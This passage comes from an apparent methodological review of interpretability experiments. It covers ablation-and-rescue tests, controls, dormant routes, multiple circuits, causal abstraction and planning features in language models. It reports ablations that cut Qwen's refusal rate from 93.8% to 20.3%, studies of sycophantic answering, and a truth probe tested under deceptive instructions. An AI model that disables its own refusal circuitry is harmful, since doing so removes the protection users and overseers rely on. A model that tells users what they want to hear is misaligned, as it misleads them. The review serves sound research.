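The ablation lowers the score by 14.677, and restoring the coordinate at every prompt token recovers 13.833 of that, or 94.2% (95% confidence interval 90.7% to 97.6%). Restoring the whole state returns exactly the original score, as it must.

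The loss corresponds to a change in behaviour. When the model wrote full replies, it refused 93.8% of the harmful prompts normally and 20.3% with the edges ablated. But Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured the rescue only on the log-odds at the end of the prompt, so we can't infer from the 94.2% how often the restored model would write a refusal.

Removing the coordinate at layer 15, with everything else intact, lowers the score by about 9, to −4.064, but restoring it after ablating the earlier stage raises the score by almost 14. The ablation may have pushed the coordinate past zero, or its other changes to the state may have made later layers more sensitive to the coordinate. Measuring the coordinate after the ablation would show which, and checking premise 1 requires that measurement anyway.

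### Does the choice of edges favour the result?

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ranked the edges by their effect on the same coordinate that they later restored, so the 94.2% figure applies only to the selected edges. It could be much lower if everything before layer 15 that contributes to refusal were ablated. Suppose that stage A has two parts that each contribute 3 to the output, but only the first acts through B. Ranking the parts by their effect on B selects only the first, and restoring B after ablating that part recovers 100% of the lost output. If both parts were ablated, restoring B would recover 50%.

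The replacement signals bias the test in the same way. They came from a run without the refusal direction, so the ablated run differs from the clean run mainly in what that direction carries and in the effects of removing it.

Even with both choices, the rescue could have failed, because an edge that strongly affects the coordinate also changes the rest of the layer 15 state, and the model could have depended on those other changes. If it had, restoring one number per token would have left much of the loss in place. The result is good evidence that these edges affect the refusal score mainly through the coordinate. A stricter test would rank the edges by their effect on the refusal score and replace their signals with ones from matched harmless prompts.

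The random sets of edges do not address this. They show that ablating an arbitrary set of 3,000 edges is not enough to stop the model refusing, but ablating them does so little damage that there is hardly anything to rescue. The missing control is restoring a different coordinate. A random direction would be too weak a control, because in a 3,584-dimensional space it would contain very little of the ablation's change. A fair control would restore a direction orthogonal to v along which the ablation had changed the state about as much as it did along v.

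The 3,000 edges also need not form complete paths from the prompt to the coordinate. The researchers found a connected set of 699 edges that recovered 98.84% of the coordinate when they replaced the signals on all other edges, but they did not run the rescue on that set. In a separate experiment, they joined it to 10,000 edges after layer 15. The combined set reproduced 85.6% of the refusal score, compared with 71.1% for an equally large set chosen without splitting the model at layer 15. This supports dividing the computation into two stages at layer 15. It doesn't test whether the coordinate alone links them, because the researchers passed the complete layer 15 state from one set to the other.

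### Sycophancy

For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used a more natural contrast. They gave the model the same questions with an instruction either to answer sycophantically or to do the opposite. They then measured how much more probable a stored sycophantic answer was under the model than a stored normal one. Changing the instruction shifted this measure by 0.397, from −0.146 to 0.251.

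They then ran the model under the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of its layer 20 state at the answer tokens with values from the other run. This is not a rescue, because the earlier stage stays active while they suppress the later one.

| Part of the layer 20 state replaced | Share of the shift removed |
|---|---|
| The sycophancy coordinate | 29.7% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.5% |
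| The complete state | 80.8% |

The coordinate accounts for under a third of the instruction's effect. Replacing the two parts separately removes 78.2% in total, so the interaction between them is small, about 2.6 points. Replacing the complete state removes less than 100% because the researchers replaced it only at the answer's tokens, so later layers can still read the instruction from the prompt.

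The two percentages come from different tests, so they don't establish that refusal runs through one direction and sycophancy does not. For refusal, the researchers did the damage through edges chosen for their effect on the coordinate, while for sycophancy they changed the instruction, which can alter the model's state in any way. Refusal might also look more spread across several directions if the contrast were between harmful and harmless requests.

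The sycophancy results show that a direction can control a behaviour without explaining most of it. Pushing the model along the sycophancy direction lowered its average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, but that direction carries less than a third of the natural effect.

### Scrambled and mismatched restorations

Restoring a stage changes the model's state, and a change of that size might help regardless of its content. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested for this by scrambling the restoration. Their prompts list which arrows exist between three points, P, Q and R. In one task, the model must say whether there is a path from P to Q to R, and in another, whether an arrow leads directly from P to R. At layer 12, they edited the activations on one of these facts so that the model treated a missing arrow as present or a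 present arrow as missing.

The edit should change the answer only when the task depends on that fact. Mohapatra and Bassett define selectivity as the difference between the edit's effects in the two tasks. For the arrow from P to Q, selectivity in Gemma-2-9B was 13.14 logits. With the edit still in place, they restored the layer 23 state at the tokens that specify how to respond to its value from the unedited run, and selectivity fell to 6.43 logits. Recovery here means removing an unwanted effect rather than restoring lost performance, but the logic is the same.

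For the control, the researchers took the vector that the restoration adds to the state, shuffled its dimensions and flipped signs at random, which keeps its size but destroys its content. Selectivity then averaged 13.30, almost the same as with no restoration. About half of the edit's selective effect therefore depends on the specific content of those tokens at layer 23. In Qwen3-14B, the share was 97%. The models may differ less than this suggests, because they restored Qwen's state at layer 32 of 40 and Gemma's at layer 23 of 42, which leaves many more layers in Gemma where the edited fact can be read again.

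The same study shows why premise 1 is not enough on its own, since a component can follow A almost perfectly and still carry hardly any of A's effect. Another edit made the models answer about fact 2 when the prompt asked about fact 1, and two attention heads in each model changed with it. In Gemma, the share of one head's response that depended on fact 2 rose by 97 percentage points, but restoring that head's unedited output reversed only 1.6% of the shift in the answer. Restoring the other Gemma head or either of the Qwen heads reversed between 0.6% and 1.4%.

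Scrambling is a fairly weak control, because a shuffled vector points in a direction that no prompt produces and may have little effect on later layers. Singh and Krishna instead set the same 64 neurons to clean values from a different scene, adjusted to change the layer's output by the same amount as the correct scene's values. The correct scene's values recovered 44.4% of the loss, while the other scene's values made the reconstruction worse (−20.2%). Restoring each of three random sets of 64 neurons recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%.

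Such controls sometimes overturn a result. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), random directions restored nearly as much accuracy as the chosen direction. To support a claim about two stages, a rescue needs most of the following checks.

| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Read B after the ablation and again after the restoration | B never fell, or later layers overwrote the restored value |
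| Ablate other components that do similar damage by another route | restoring B helps after any damage |
| Restore a scrambled change of the same size, as Mohapatra and Bassett did | any change of that size helps |
| Restore B from a different input, as Singh and Krishna did | any natural value of B helps |
| Restore another direction that the ablation changed as much | B is one of many directions that would do |
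| Restore the complete state at every token | errors in the code, if recovery is not 100% |
| Choose A by its effect on the output, using separate prompts | the selection of A builds in the route through B |
| Hold B down while A is active | an interaction between A and B goes unnoticed |

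## Rescues that fail or mislead

A rescue test can mislead because performance can return even when A does not act through B, or stay low even when A does. The simpler controls do not detect all of these errors.

### Compensation

In the toy model, removing the parallel component u from the clean run lowers the output from 4.5 to 2.5. Stage B doesn't depend on u, so b stays at its clean value of 1, and setting it to that value changes nothing. But doubling b to 2 raises the output back to 4.5. A researcher who reported only that boosting B fully restored the output would wrongly suggest that u acts through B.

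The gain shows only that B can make up for the loss of u. To avoid this error, a researcher has to show first that B fell, and then raise it no further than its clean value. For example, with a removed and b restored to 1, the output is 4, and the missing 0.5 is A's direct effect. Raising b slightly further, to 1.17, gives 4.5, which hides the direct effect completely.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* deliberately tested for compensation. BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, has a separate path for each. The researchers weakened a direction belonging to the generation path, then amplified 16 directions belonging to the understanding path by 10%. On a task about geometric shapes, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 18.8% and then rose to 33.6%, a recovery of 86%. On a task about following directions, it fell from 58.0% to 3.6%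 and rose only to 4.8%. Accuracy on non-spatial control tasks also rose, by 5.1 points. The researchers concluded that the understanding path holds useful information that isn't specific to spatial tasks. The amplification was not based on what weakening the generation direction had removed from the understanding path, so the 86% doesn't measure the share of the generation path's effect that normally passes through the understanding path.

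### Recovery from almost any push

In the same study, the researchers attempted a rescue in Chameleon-7B, another model trained on text and images. They computed a direction as the difference between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens, and removed it from the residual stream after layer 5. Accuracy on 250 questions about whether written navigation instructions lead back to the starting point fell from 47.2% to 34.0%. When they added a fixed amount of the same direction after layer 6, accuracy rose to 42.0%, recovering 61% of the loss.

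Adding random directions of the same size produced an average gain of 6.8 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the chosen direction was hardly better than a random one. The random results also varied too much for the test to have shown that the direction was special, because even a complete recovery of 13.2 points would have been less than one standard deviation above the random average.

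The researchers concluded in an appendix that the lost performance can be recovered in the next layer, but not that only this direction can recover it. They suggest that partly restoring the size of the residual stream relieves some of the damage. In the main text, they make the stronger claim that the rescue is specific to the layers where the direction matters, citing the lack of recovery from the same procedure at layers 20 and 21. But the ablation at layer 20 had not lowered accuracy, so there was nothing to recover there.

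The design may explain why random directions did so well. The ablation removed a different amount from each token, and adding a fixed amount can't restore that pattern. Doubling the added amount reduced accuracy to 0%. Guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so some of the drop to 34% may have come from replies that gave no valid answer. Adding a vector in any of many directions might make the model give valid answers again. A better rescue would restore each token's coordinate along the direction to its clean value.

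The evidence from removal is much stronger. Removing the chosen direction from layers 0 to 7 lowered scores by 15.2 points more on spatial tasks than on control tasks. For 20 random directions, scaled so that the removed vectors were equally large, this difference averaged −1.9 points. An ablation effect can be specific to one direction even when the rescue works with almost any direction, so each test needs its own random controls.

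### A dormant route

Restoring exactly the clean value of a coordinate that fell can still give a false rescue. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen when a researcher patches one direction of a component instead of the whole component. The direction can combine two unrelated parts:

- a disconnected part, which differs between the two runs but which no later component reads
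- a dormant part, which later components would respond to but which has the same value in both runs

Patching either the disconnected part or the dormant part alone cannot change the output. When their sum is patched, the difference in the disconnected part determines the size of the patch, which also moves the dormant part.

Their example is a network with three hidden units. An input x sets the units to (x, 0, x), and the output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3, which equals x. Unit 1 is disconnected, unit 2 is dormant, and unit 3 carries the signal. To turn this into a rescue, suppose an ablation removes the input and the researcher restores the coordinate (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2.

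| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate restored | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 both restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coordinate falls from 0.71 to 0 and returns to exactly 0.71, and recovery is 100%. But the output now comes from unit 2, which is 0 in the clean run and so contributes nothing there. The error is visible in the last row, where restoring units 1 and 2 to their full clean values recovers nothing because it sets unit 2 back to 0.

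Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. The patches came from prompts with the two names in the opposite order. They searched for directions in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work found contributes little to the circuit, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

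| What the researchers patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Intervening on one direction in the MLP had a large effect, while intervening on the whole activation containing it had almost none. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected from its output. A search even found a direction with a stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence about what the trained MLP does.

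### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that this geometry is common but reject the name "illusion", regarding the geometry as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information. They also object to the test that patches only a direction's connected part. They calculate that unit 3, the genuine carrier in the three-unit network, keeps only 20% of its effect under this test, so the test would wrongly reject it.

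The same calculation gives 40% for the direction that exploits the dormant unit, so the false direction does better than the true one. But Makelov and colleagues rescale the connected part to length 1 before patching along it. Both directions then keep their whole effect, because the network has only one output. The test therefore fails to identify the true direction in this network, with or without rescaling. This weakens the toy example but not the results for GPT-2, where the test clearly separated the two trained directions.

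Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that the effect is large for a single component, because several components in a circuit often carry the same signal, and three with this effect would change the answer. They also reported dormant routes in factual recall, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the other fact's answer.

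The MLP may instead contain two directions that carry the signal but normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely that so many MLPs would contain signals that cancel almost exactly. Whether the direction is dormant or cancelled, the MLP as a whole passes on almost none of the signal in the clean run, so a rescue through that direction doesn't show that A normally acts through the MLP.

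Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant routes in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, to study how often patches rely on such routes. The routes are inactive on every test prompt, so they don't affect the models' normal answers. Switching them off shows which successful patches depended on them. When Liu and Chen trained patching directions on these models, most successful patches on a task about "he" and "she" relied mainly on the planted routes. The share was 81% to 100% for routes that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range.

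Grant and colleagues had measured how far patched activations lie from natural ones, but Liu and Chen found that such distances did not identify these cases. On the same task, two common distance measures ranked patches that used a planted route above patches that did not in only 21–46% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. Liu and Chen got better results further downstream, where they limited later neurons to their range in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. This test ranked the patches correctly 82–100% of the time when the route pushed single neurons out of range, but only 39–70% of the time in the three larger models when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

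At most 0.8% of successful patches in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for unmodified Qwen2.5-7B in one verb-agreement experiment where the researchers barred the search from the direction that normally carries the information. Optimised searches therefore exploit dormant routes when they are available. Such routes seem rare in ordinary use, although the test can miss routes that keep every neuron in range.

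The simplest precaution in a rescue is to test restoring the whole component as well as restoring only the chosen direction. If the direction recovers much more than the component that contains it, the recovery probably depends on a dormant or cancelled signal. How the researcher chose the direction also matters. Unlike a difference between average activations, such as the refusal direction, a direction trained to change the output can include a part whose average is the same in both sets of prompts.

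### Gate heads and router heads

The opposite error is to conclude from a failed rescue that A doesn't act through B. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that was structured like a rescue but restored little performance. Each prompt contained ten labelled tokens. The researchers added a concept vector to the residual stream at one of these tokens, or at none, and the model had to answer with that token's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer.

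Researchers identified two groups of attention heads in each of three models. The gate heads are 32 heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports an injection. They are separate from the gate features that other researchers found with transcoders. The router heads are one or two heads in a later layer that affect which position the model names. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%.

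Zou and colleagues tested whether the routers could restore reports. They started from runs with an injection and set each of the two groups' outputs to those from a run either with or without an injection, testing all four combinations. The table shows how often the models reported any position, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens.

| Gate outputs | Router outputs | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
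|---|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified | unmodified | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| without injection | free to respond | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |
| without injection | with injection | 23.7% | 46.1% | 26.3% |
| with injection | without injection | 50.7% | 68.4% | 61.8% |
| without injection | without injection | 16.6% | 38.6% | 20.6% |

If the gates are stage A and the routers are stage B, the second row is the ablation and the third is the rescue. The recovery fraction is 12% for Qwen, 19% for LLaMA and 12% for Gemma.

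### Why a rescue can fail

A low recovery fraction has at least three possible explanations. A may affect the output through a second route that bypasses B. The output may require both A and B, so restoring B can do little while A is missing. Or the researcher may have restored only part of B, restored it at the wrong tokens or layers, or given it the wrong value.

Suppose a is 1 in the clean run and b and b₂, two parts of stage B, both copy a. In each row of the next table, the clean output is 4, removing a lowers it to 0, and restoring b alone raises it to 1.

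| Explanation | Rule for the output | a removed, b restored | a intact, b held at 0 | a removed, b and b₂ restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second route | b + 3a | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Joint requirement | b + 3ab | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Incomplete restoration | b + 3b₂ | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Suppressing b while leaving a intact identifies the joint requirement, because the output falls to 0 only under that explanation. To distinguish the other two explanations, the researcher has to restore more of stage B. The researcher must define B without relying on the result, since otherwise b₂ could count either as part of the stage or as a route around it.

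In the fourth row of their results, Zou and colleagues held the routers down while the gates stayed active. This lowered reports by 11.6 points in Qwen, 6.3 in LLaMA and 14.4 in Gemma, whereas switching off the gates lowered them by 43.8, 35.4 and 56.9 points. If reporting required both groups jointly, the two interventions would have lowered reports by similar amounts, so a joint requirement can explain only a small part of the failed rescue. Most of the gates' effect on whether the model reports anything doesn't depend on these routers, although Zou and colleagues describe the relation as a gating mechanism and the gates can suppress reports when the routers supply a position.

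It is unclear whether there is a second route or the restoration was incomplete. The rescue pooled all 100 pairs of injection positions, so the routers' outputs usually came from an injection at a different position from the run's own. The routers are only one or two heads, and Zou and colleagues did not study the MLPs, which may carry part of the signal.

Another of their experiments suggests that the rescue missed a real route in Gemma. In runs without an injection, setting the gates to their outputs from an injected run raised reports from 12.2% to 62.6%. When the researchers also held the routers at their normal outputs, reports rose only to 42.7%. About 39% of the gates' effect therefore passed through the routers, although the rescue recovered only 12%. The share passing through the routers was 18% in Qwen and 5% in LLaMA.

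The two Gemma figures needn't agree, because Zou and colleagues selected different gates for each patching direction, with 18 of the 32 heads in common. Even the 39% may be low for gates in general, because the researchers fixed the routers' attention on the correct position while selecting the gates for this experiment. The search therefore couldn't favour heads that act by changing where the routers attend.

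An experiment to separate the remaining explanations would keep the gates switched off and restore the routers from an injection at the run's own position. It would then restore the other heads in the router layer, then the later MLPs, measuring reports after each step. A large gain in reports from the correct position or the other heads would mean the original restoration was incomplete. If reports returned only with the later MLPs, and restoring the whole router layer had left those MLPs' outputs low, the gates must reach them by a second route.

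## How far a result reaches: other prompts, other circuits, other descriptions

Researchers can claim too much from a rescue experiment even when it passes every control. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu restored one coordinate in Qwen, most of the lost refusal score returned. This doesn't establish that the coordinate does the same job on other prompts, that the 3,000 ablated edges are the only circuit that feeds it, or that it represents a decision to refuse. Each of these claims needs its own test.

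### Moving a state to another prompt

A rescue restores the value a component had on the same prompt. That value may contain anything needed to answer the prompt, such as the numbers in the question, so restoring it can repair the damage whatever the component's role. If the component carries an instruction such as "add", copying its state into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* applies this test to attention heads in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on questions about clock times and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of questions. For the most important of these heads, restoring its output on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it on the answer's tokens repaired 6%.

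The researcher then copied this head's state from a question about adding hours into a matched question about subtracting them. The log-probability of the source question's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where both questions required the same computation, it rose by even more, 1.338. Impossible answers also became more likely. The head therefore seems to carry a broad record of its prompt rather than an instruction to add.

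In the main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads repaired most of the damage from within the prompt, but none transferred a computation. When tested for transfer, five had almost no effect or a negative one, and the other three moved the scores about as much as the controls did.

A failed transfer is weak evidence unless the method can detect a successful one. In Qwen, adding a function vector for a comparison task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never changed the answer when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The researcher also trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract single digits. In one run, the model formed a compact signal for the operation. Pushing that signal towards the other operation changed the answer to match 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random push.

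Neither control matches the experiments on heads, which were meant to override an explicit instruction in a full-sized model. The failures are therefore weak evidence that no transferable state exists. The tests also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type, and did not examine MLPs.

A failed transfer counts against a label such as "the addition head", but not against the claim that A acts through B on the original prompt. A researcher can check whether the same two stages operate on other prompts by repeating the ablation and rescue there, which is a less demanding test than moving a state between prompts.

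### Two circuits for one behaviour

In the toy model, removing a lowers the output by 3.5 and removing b lowers it by 3. The sets {a} and {b} do not overlap, but each is necessary for most of the output because a and b are successive steps on one route. Several sets can also pass a test of sufficiency if either of two routes can produce the behaviour, as in the OR arrangement described earlier.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found two such sets in Mamba-2, a language model that carries a compressed state from token to token instead of using attention. Each head has a gate that controls how strongly a token changes the state, and some gates respond strongly to line breaks and to the marker that opens a text. Jiang and Zhang selected one set of heads for gates that respond specifically to the opening marker, and the other for the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter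 model, only 13 of the 254 heads in the high-activation set were also in the marker set.

They zeroed each set, measured how much the model's prediction loss rose, and subtracted the rise from zeroing random sets of the same size. They then repeated this without the shared heads.

| Model and tokens predicted | Marker set | High-activation set | Marker set, shared heads left out | High-activation set, shared heads left out |
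|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both complete sets pass the ablation test in every row. Line breaks in the larger model are the only case where both sets still matter without the shared heads. At the start of a text in that model, nearly all of the high-activation set's effect comes from the 13 shared heads. The small overlap therefore makes the two circuits look more different than they are, although in the last row two sets with no head in common both do more damage than random heads. Recording one set's activations while ablating the other would show whether the two sets are successive steps.

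Jiang and Zhang think the pattern arises because all the channels of a Mamba-2 head share one gate. Their evidence is that they did not see it in Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate, or in four Pythia transformers. But when the models had to retrieve a sentence from a longer text, zeroing the marker set made both Mamba models fail all 30 trials. Zeroing other units with similarly large activations left Mamba-2 unharmed but made Mamba-1 fail every time, so retrieval in Mamba-1 also depends on units outside the marker set.

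In a very small network, researchers can count every circuit that computes a function on its own. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could label each part's neurons as logic gates in 536 ways that agreed with the neurons' activations. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

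Many of these circuits may differ only trivially, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. A network trained on one tiny task also has spare capacity, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer such circuits when they trained networks on several logical functions at once. Stricter tests can also rule out some circuits. In the small network of *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, several circuits had perfect scores for necessity and sufficiency, but patching everything outside each circuit singled out one set of neurons. Different choices of connections between those neurons still scored equally well.

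### One circuit for several tasks

The same components can also appear in the circuits for unrelated tasks. Using one search method on two Gemma models, Li and Subramani found that the overlap between the circuits of heads and MLPs for any two of their six tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. Two random sets, each containing a tenth of a model's components, would overlap by only about 0.05. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLPs and three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the text. Such a component can have a real effect on a later stage without that effect being specific to the task.

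With circuits of single neurons, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, depending on the search method. But only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples, compared with 78% to 89% for attention heads and MLPs.

Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as neurons. On average, 17% of an example's circuit consisted of features that recurred in half the examples. Most of the features in an attribution graph might therefore be absent from the graph for the next prompt. A supernode could still recur when its individual features don't, but these measurements would not detect that.

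### A real effect with the wrong label

Researchers often name a component after something they can read from it, but ablating the component doesn't test whether the name is correct. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that reads truth from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to judge statements deceptively and ranked the layer 20 features twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

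Ablating features near the top of both rankings changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for random features. The comparison favors the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their influence on the answer. But the 6% result shows that a feature can contribute strongly to a truth probe and still have little effect on the model's answers.

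Even the shared features may be wrongly labeled "truth". In one test, ablating them changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and the model did not become more accurate. We would expect the same result from features that simply promote the word "True". Asking the model to answer "A" for true statements and "B" for false ones would help distinguish the two descriptions.

### Testing a stated algorithm

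Causal abstraction makes a description of a network precise enough for an experiment to show that it is wrong. The researcher writes down an algorithm, states which part of the network holds each of its variables, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Suppose a network adds three digits p, q and r. The hypothesis might be that it first computes s = p + q, holds s in a certain group of neurons, and then adds r.

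An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, setting s to its source value of 9 and keeping r at 3 gives 12. Copying the group's activations from the source run into the base run should therefore make the network answer 12. If the group held only p, the network would answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues point out that it reduces to ordinary accuracy when the base and source are always the same input. So evidence about the internal steps has to come from pairs that differ.

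Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests replacements that, according to the hypothesis, should make no difference. If the group holds only p + q, replacing its activations on the input 1, 2, 3 with those from 3, 0, 7 should leave the answer at 6, because the first two digits sum to 3 in both inputs. If the group held only p, the answer would change to 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. Researchers make such replacements at random and check whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

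A vague hypothesis can pass scrubbing too easily. If the hypothesis is that the group holds all three digits, scrubbing allows replacements only from identical inputs, which change nothing. An interchange intervention is a stricter test. In the example above, the hypothesis predicts an answer of 15, so an answer of 12 would refute it.

Both methods test only hypotheses that someone has proposed. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong ones may miss the actual causal structure. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out other hypotheses. When Méloux and colleagues tested two different algorithms on their XOR network, 159 ways of assigning variables to neurons gave perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

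### Mappings that fit anything

A network may spread a variable such as s over many neurons. Researchers then use an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most use linear maps, as in distributed alignment search, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear ones.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. The proof needs only fairly weak assumptions, roughly that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible answer. In the example with three digits, a flexible map could identify the input from its activations and compute p + q itself. After an intervention, it could return activations that make the later layers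 give the predicted answer. The map would be doing the addition, so the perfect score would be no evidence of how the network adds.

In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to reach 100% interchange accuracy on indirect object identification in untrained language models with random weights.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but a linear map could miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly, and there is evidence that models encode some information this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. Their experiments do suggest that the map's complexity is informative, since the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as the models trained. Fitting the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights would also help, because a high score there would come from the map rather than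 from anything the model had learned.

### Planning, with the conditions fixed beforehand

A researcher can decide in advance what a label such as "planning" requires, even if the label doesn't describe an algorithm. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote that word. Changing the planned word altered both the end of the line and the text leading up to it.

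*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* builds on this result to set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a planned word must cause the model to write that word later (forward planning) and to write text before it that prepares for it (backward planning). When a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", a feature for "Austin" may already be active at "Texas" and cause the answer. But the model would probably write "is" without that feature, so this is not backward planning. The example would count as planning under a definition that required only that a probe could predict the coming word.

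The researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should be completed with "an accountant", so the model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest never wrote it.

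The researchers set a model's features for the planned noun to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, though almost only when the correct article was "an". Amplifying random features did not help. The planned noun therefore affects the word before it, as backward planning requires.

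The attribution graphs suggested an intermediate stage, in which features for "accountant" activate features for saying "an". To test this, the researchers changed the noun features while freezing all the others. The effects became much weaker, so most of the effect passes through other features. This rules out the explanation that the noun features mainly raise the article's logit directly. But because all the other features were frozen at once, it doesn't show that the features for saying "an" are the ones responsible. A task choosing between "is" and "are" also gave positive results, while one with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was less successful.

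The researchers collected 985 opening lines for rhyming couplets, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyming sound and amplified features for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which supports the idea that they plan rhymes ahead.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, so a researcher who checked only whether the earlier text changed might have reported backward planning too. The researchers used a stricter criterion and tested whether the new text made the new rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines, then had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after either, so the new text had not made that rhyme easier to reach.

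This is evidence against strong backward planning in these couplets, but does not rule it out. The automatic search missed some rhyme features, and the researchers multiplied the ones it found by −3 or 7, which may have disturbed the text in other ways. Larger models also did slightly better on the stricter test.

In a few couplets, the largest model had a feature for a specific coming word, such as "night", rather than for a sound. The researchers used such features to steer the models' continuations of 100 simple stories. The models often wrote the chosen word, and the larger ones sometimes built a fitting phrase around it, such as "in the night". But few continuations contained the word while also staying coherent and adapting the text before it, and the results depended on the strength of the steering. "Planning" is therefore a well-supported description of how the largest of these Qwen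 models chooses "an", but not of how it usually writes a rhyming line.
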